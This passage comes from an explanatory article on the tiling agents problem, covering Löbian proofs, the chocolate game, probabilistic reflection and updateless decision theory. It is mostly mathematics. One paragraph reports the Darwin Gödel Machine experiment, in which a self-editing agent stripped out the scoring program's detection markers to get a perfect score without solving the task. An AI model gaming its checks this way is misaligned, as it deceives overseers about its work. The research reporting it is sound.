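The repaired descending sequence does bring back the procrastination paradox, because an agent using Dₙ can justify waiting with only the soundness axioms for Dₙ₊₁. These agents avoid contradiction because each expects some later agent's number to encode a contradiction in ZF. That later agent would have no soundness axioms and would have to press the button itself, but no such agent exists.

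Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox if the agent must prove that someone will press the button by t + κ. For all the agent knows, κ is 0 and the deadline may be now, so it presses the button immediately. But for the same reason, it can't leave its successor a job that takes time to finish. The method suits goals that involve keeping something safe.

### Safety goals and stronger axioms

Goals of this kind also allow a descending sequence of sound theories. Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the condition about ZF but requires less trust. Each theory has only the axiom that the next one is consistent if n does not encode a contradiction in ZF. These axioms are true because all the theories are consistent.

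Consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", as long as a computer could calculate what happens in the world. Suppose the successor's theory proved that its plan would never destroy the world, but the plan would destroy it at step 500. Calculating the first 500 steps would prove the opposite within the same theory, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory's conclusions about safety must therefore be true. This argument doesn't work for the button, because no finite calculation can refute the claim that someone will press it eventually.

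Fallenstein and Soares extended this to utilities. In their model, an untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a fixed fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof fails. The two options are compared by their infinite sums of utility, with later steps counting for less. But if the action were worse, a finite calculation would show it, because at some point the fallback's total so far would exceed the action's total so far plus the most the action could still earn. The claim that the action is at least as good therefore has the same form as the claim that the world is never destroyed, and the sound sequence can handle it.

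Such a sequence can be strengthened only so far. Łełyk and Walsh call a theory 2-consistent if it stays consistent with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a calculation can check the last part. An earlier theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh shows that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. A theory that has the full soundness schema for its successor proves that the successor is 2-consistent, and more. So if a program can list an endless sequence with full trust at every step, some of its theories must prove false statements. The false belief about ZF is one example. Łełyk and Walsh found sequences of 2-consistent theories with more complicated definitions, but no program can list those, so they would be of little use to an agent that has to write its successor's code.

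Fallenstein and Soares also applied their analysis to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. The machine faces the familiar obstacle that it can't prove a new version using the same theory is safe. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof for any action, including the best one, and the rewrite would be no improvement.

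Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, addressed the problem with working software. They used HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as numbers. They assumed the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by forming unions or collections of subsets. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL, and their code could prove, for a given statement φ, that if HOL proves φ, then φ is true. But the proof of φ can't use the assumption itself, so the method works only once.

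Model polymorphism, an existing technique related to the method with κ, has been implemented to let each version of a system approve the next. For example, an operating system may be allowed to replace itself with a new version but never to overwrite a certain file. Safe(t, v) means that version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of a nested series of t inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). To rely on this proof for t updates, the current system has to assume t + 1 cardinals. It also has to stay safe for t + 1 updates, because installing v is itself an update. The number of cardinals assumed therefore rises with the number of updates covered, and v can use the same argument to approve its own successor.

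The assumption has to hold for every t, and it does if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still. This is a strong assumption, but set theorists commonly study it, unlike the claim that ZF is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs but left building an actual self-modifying system for future work.

### Changing the logic of belief

Two other proposals change what the agent has to believe. Weaver calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system, every statement implies its own assertibility, but the reverse doesn't always hold, and the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. If designers let the agent act on assertible statements as it would on proved ones, it can use its assistant's report without fetching the proof. A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, and to allow it Weaver needed an endless series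 of unspecified numbers, each less than the last, much like κ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead drops the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. In the paper's two logics, an agent may believe a statement only if, as far as the agent can tell, it might know the statement. Löb's theorem then no longer follows for belief, so the agent can believe without contradiction that its beliefs are consistent. But these logics don't describe actions or successors, so it remains open whether such an agent could approve its equal.

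### The chocolate game

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the forum user cousin_it, reduces the problem to a small game. A program X either gets an offer of chocolate or sees the code of another program, Y, and must say whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. X can ask an oracle whether PA proves any given statement.

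A program can win by taking the chocolate and refusing all successors, or by accepting only exact copies of itself. A more general rule is to accept a successor Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. A program that follows this rule wins, but it rejects itself. For PA to prove that the program wins, PA would have to prove that every provable winner really is a winner. PA can prove that a program that refuses chocolate is a loser, so PA would have to prove that no PA proof shows that program to be a winner. This would prove PA's own consistency, which PA cannot do.

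Löb's theorem suggests a more permissive rule, under which X accepts Y exactly when PA proves the statement S, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, since S is trivial when Y is X. But X also accepts every loser, including one that refuses chocolate. By the rules of the game, if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner, so X's acceptance of Y implies S. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, where □S means "PA proves S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, whatever Y is.

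The rule that succeeds counts the steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses it, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then neither can Y.

X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose within two. Then Y can't lose within two, so X can't lose within three, and so on. X also accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. The Löbian trick fails here because, if X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n, while the rule requires the same n for both. Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. According to cousin_it,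 at least one program passes the step-counting rule but not Wei Dai's.

### A proof at every step

James Payor returned to the game in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). His rule requires a proof that each later successor will come with its own proof when the time comes, rather than a proof now that all of them will take the chocolate. Payor credits the idea to a commenter who suggested it 13 years earlier.

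Let T be the theory that the programs use. Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y it accepts, T proves that Y is good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", where Gödel's method allows it. Payor's program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. It accepts itself for a simple reason:

1. Bot is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y it accepts, □Good(Y).
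2. Bot accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y).
3. So Bot is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y, □Good(Y) → □Good(Y).
4. T proves this at once, so □Good(Bot), and Bot accepts Bot.

In the register example, the parent could easily show that its successor would have a T-proof for whatever it wrote. It failed at line 2, where it had to show that the proof's conclusion would be true. Bot's designers take that step for it. If they believe that T is sound, they can follow any chain of successors and conclude that each will take the chocolate.

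One commenter worried that several different properties might fit the definition of "good", in which case programs using different ones wouldn't trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all such properties provably equivalent. Bot also accepts the program that accepts only provable winners, though that program can't accept itself.

But Bot wrongly rejects a program that accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is provably good. If T is sound, that program is safe, because the proof of Y's goodness does exist and its conclusion is true. To approve the program, Bot would need to prove □□Good(Y) → □Good(Y) for every Y. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only when it already proves □Good(Y), which a sound T never does if Y refuses chocolate. Bot can therefore trust a copy of itself but not a report that a proof exists. Weaver's machine had the same difficulty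 with its assistant. Payor calls the method brittle, since it works only because the successor searches for proofs in the same way as its parent.

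## Agents that reason with probabilities

Outside mathematics, an agent can rarely prove that an action will turn out well, so it has to weigh probabilities. The obvious way to adapt the proof-based rule is to let the agent take any action whose expected utility passes a threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper uses a bet on a coin to show what goes wrong with this rule.

Suppose that an agent accepts any bet with an expected utility of at least $20. One bet pays $50 with probability 3/8 and $10 otherwise, depending on a coin that the agent can't see, so its expected utility is $25. But an untrusted component, like the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model, chooses which bets to propose to the agent, and this component can see the coin. It proposes the bet only when the bet will pay $10. Each time, the agent calculates an expected utility of $25, accepts, and receives $10.

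A valid proof is valid no matter who supplies it or why, so an agent that acts on proofs can safely use a suggester it doesn't trust. But expected utility depends on what the agent knows, and here the proposal is evidence about the coin. An agent that took this into account would value the bet at $10 and refuse it. To do so, it would have to understand how the suggester chooses its proposals, which may be impossible if the suggester is smarter. A parent judging a successor has the same difficulty. It may know that the successor accepts only bets that seem worth at least $20, but it can't conclude that those bets will pay $20 on average.

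### Rules for accepting a rewrite

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also compared satisficing with two other rules, maximising and accepting any improvement, using an asteroid as an example. Suppose an asteroid is approaching the Earth and the agent's utility is the percentage chance that it misses. With invented numbers, doing nothing gives 10, launching a small rocket gives 30, and launching a large one gives 85.

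A satisficer whose designers set its threshold at 90, before anyone saw the asteroid, would reject all three options. With a threshold of 20, it might settle for the small rocket. A maximiser would choose the large rocket, but it has to compare every option, and no real agent can compare every program it might become. An agent that accepts any improvement could start with the small rocket and switch when it thought of the large one. Its standard adjusts to the asteroid because it compares each proposal with its present plan. But it would also approve a successor that launches the small rocket and never looks for anything better, since 30 is more than 10, so the rule is no more reflectively stable than satisficing.

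Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts an improvement only with a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code, but not the language model it runs on. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one to modify, and runs the result on coding benchmarks. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

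Tests are much easier to obtain than proofs, but a rewrite can pass them without doing what the designers want. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version of the agent removed the markers that the scoring program needed to detect such claims, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

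An agent that judges its future decisions by expected utility needs probabilities for statements about itself. Probability theory had no equivalent of Gödel's methods for self-reference in logic. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* describes this gap as the first big obstacle to tiling theorems for such agents.

A contradiction follows if a system always knows its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 1/2". If the system gives G a probability below 1/2, it is certain that it does, so it is certain of G and gives it probability 1. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false and gives it probability 0.

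Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, avoided the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small margin of error. If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does, but it needn't know the exact value. G then gets a probability of exactly 1/2. The system knows that this value is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it can't tell whether it is below 1/2, so it remains undecided about G.

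Such a system can trust itself in a way that PA can't. It gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0, and it is certain that this probability is below 10%. It is therefore also certain that "if I am at least 90% sure that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied to this kind of belief, the system would have to accept 0 = 1. The theorem doesn't apply because its proof needs the step from □L to □□L, which a system that knows its probabilities only to within a margin can't always take. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any particular agent tiles, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*.

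No computer could run the system that Christiano and colleagues described. Reflective oracles, a related tool from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also let agents form beliefs about themselves and others like them, but only in an imaginary world where any computation can look ahead to the output of any other. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily trust it, so *Seeking Collaborators* concludes that results based on these oracles wouldn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

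### Trust between logical inductors

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is meant for agents that haven't had time to work everything out. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it treats those probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs trade contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true. It sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The usual argument for the laws of probability, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of every belief. Logical induction drops that assumption and requires only that the agent's mistakes not be easy to exploit.

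Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for an agent that uses this method. On each turn, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. The result is that, in the long run, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting another program make its next few choices. This result assumes that the agent expects as much utility from "whatever I do next" as from the specific action it will take, even if something else chose its last few actions.

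The result is limited in three ways. It covers only programs whose choices the agent can quickly calculate in advance, so it avoids the hard case of a successor that the agent can't predict. It also holds only for a fixed number of steps, because each further step requires the agent to have learned to trust itself in more situations, and it may not learn fast enough. Similarly, a swimmer might know that she would reach a distant island if she kept swimming, but stay ashore for fear of giving up on the way. Finally, because utility depends only on the agent's actions, the model can't represent another party predicting the agent, so in Newcomb's problem the agent would learn to take both boxes.

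### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from a decision theory that handles prediction better. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI. An AI that trusted people in this sense wouldn't want to interfere when they decided to shut it down.

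An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that has updated on this sees only a loss of $10 and refuses to pay. UDT pays, because before the flip a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 and a policy of refusing was worth $0. Before the flip, the agent that refuses would have wanted to commit itself to paying, which gave it a reason to rewrite itself. UDT seems not to need such commitments.

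Wei Dai proposed two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). E denotes expected utility under the agent's prior, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes after each possible observation.

- UDT 1.0 deals with one observation at a time. After observing o, it takes the action a with the highest E(utility, given that I respond to o with a).
- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once. It adopts the policy π with the highest E(utility, given that my policy is π).

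The two differ in a game with a red button and a green button. The agent presses one, loses its memory of doing so, is told that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $5 for pressing red twice, $10 for pressing green twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

Let p be the probability that the agent's other self presses red. Pressing red is then worth 5p, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p). Red is better if 5p > 10 − 10p, which means that p is greater than 2/3. A UDT 1.0 agent with a prior like this will press red both times and get $5. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, sees that two greens pay $10, and chooses them. (If nobody told the agent which round it was in, both rounds would present the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would choose green too.)

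UDT 1.0 doesn't always tile. If p is 0.8, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. But if the agent could press green in the first round and also rewrite itself to press green in the second, that would be worth $10, so it would prefer the rewrite.

### Three tiling theorems

In the model that Demski and colleagues use, self-modifying actions force the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. One can turn any policy into one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing the forced responses directly into the policy.

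The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Punishing agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ isn't. The stranger who offered the paperclip maximiser a billion paperclips would violate this assumption if he were paying for the rewrite itself and not for what the agent did afterwards. In a fair world, every self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as a policy that behaves the same way without self-modifying. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. It might do so to break a tie, but it would not expect to lose anything by it.

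The proof is easy because UDT 1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another part whose decisions it can't predict. The authors point out that no powerful agent could be built this way. UDT 1.0 is closer to the Vingean principle because it makes each choice while uncertain about the others.

The next theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if the world is fair and the agent has no coordination problems. An agent has no coordination problems if, whenever some policy is at least as good overall as its own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own choice. The button game violates this assumption when p is 0.8, because green in both rounds is the best policy but green looks worse than red in each round. If the agent strictly preferred a rewrite, the policy with the same behaviour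 and no rewrite would be just as good overall, so under the assumption its action would have to look at least as good, which contradicts the preference. The authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only on the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about its own decision rule. For example, a hypothetical greenhouse controller that acts in the morning and again at noon could rewrite itself in the morning so that it will open the vents at noon. The theorem allows this limited kind of rewrite, which fixes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further rewrite.

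Let r be the rewrite, r′ the action of pretending to make it, and v the action of opening the vents. E(x, y) is the expected utility if the agent does x in the morning and y at noon, and E(x) is the expected utility if it does x in the morning, with nothing assumed about noon. The maximum over x covers only morning actions that aren't rewrites.

| Expression | What the controller does | Value | Why the step holds |
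|---|---|---|---|
| E(r) | Rewrites its noon response | 50 | Starting point |
| = E(r′, v) | Pretends to rewrite it, then opens the vents | 50 | Fairness |
| ≤ max over x of E(x, v) | Waters the plants, then opens the vents | 55 | Watering is the best ordinary morning action to go with v |
| ≤ max over x and y of E(x, y) | Waters the plants, then lowers the blinds | 60 | This is the best pair of actions |
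| ≤ max over x of E(x, the noon half of the best pair) | Waters the plants, then does whatever belongs to the best pair | 60 | Faith in its own choice |
| = max over x of E(x, the best noon action by itself) | Waters the plants, then does whatever looks best at noon | 60 | Coordination |
| = max over x of E(x) | Waters the plants | 60 | Knowledge of its own rule |

Fairness means that a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and then taking the forced action anyway. Faith means that the controller expects at least 60 when it knows that its noon action will be the one from the best pair but doesn't know that this action is lowering the blinds. Coordination means that the controller is certain that the noon action that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair. The controller also knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already knows that it will do whatever looks best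 at noon, and being told this doesn't change what it expects. The rewrite is worth 50 and watering is worth 60, so the controller has no reason to rewrite itself.

In the last three rows, the controller has only a description of its noon action, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in a way that the other two don't. But Demski and colleagues describe the assumption of faith as almost a violation of that principle. The controller must either know how good its noon choice will be or overestimate it, though it doesn't need to know what the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The proof depends on this assumption, because a controller that was more cautious about its unknown noon choice and valued watering at only 45 would prefer the rewrite at 50.

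The authors also call the limits on self-modification severe. A real system that edited its own code would usually change its response to many observations at once, and the edit might lead to further edits. They expect to be able to relax the limits considerably, but not to remove them for agents that learn. An agent can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself, such as one made through an endless chain of rewrites, so it can't learn whether the change was good. Another weakness is that the agent needs expected utilities for statements about its own expected utilities. The work of Christiano and colleagues could make this consistent, but not practical to compute.

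### When the prior is poor

Logical induction might provide a more realistic basis, but it conflicts with UDT's reliance on a prior. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. An agent that always acted on those beliefs would be choosing its actions nearly arbitrarily.

Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging to show what they would like instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. When the real flip lands on tails, Omega might consider only what the agent would have done on heads after the practice flips it actually saw. In that case, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads, h, and pay if 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen,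 the best policy is to pay whatever they show, as though the coin were fair.

UDT 1.1 uses the practice flips exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account. The proposal is for an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. This would reduce the damage from a poor prior, but nobody has yet shown how to get a logical inductor to do it.

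It isn't even clear what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks, without any new evidence from outside, so its policy has to depend on its complete state of belief. But at any moment a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any statement that has one. Eisenstat has proposed a modification that extends the agent's beliefs to such long statements. With some further conditions, this is conjectured to lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but the theorem has not been proved.

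Demski's later paper *Communication & Trust* removes a different simplification from the earlier theorems, which treat rewrites as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), the new paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to how a physical machine works, since it might accidentally damage itself. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski traces the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT might communicate with each other, though Demski regards the result as only an incremental improvement.

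Demski has since returned to agents that do update on what they learn. His page (*Abram Demski*) at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that would model trust with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.
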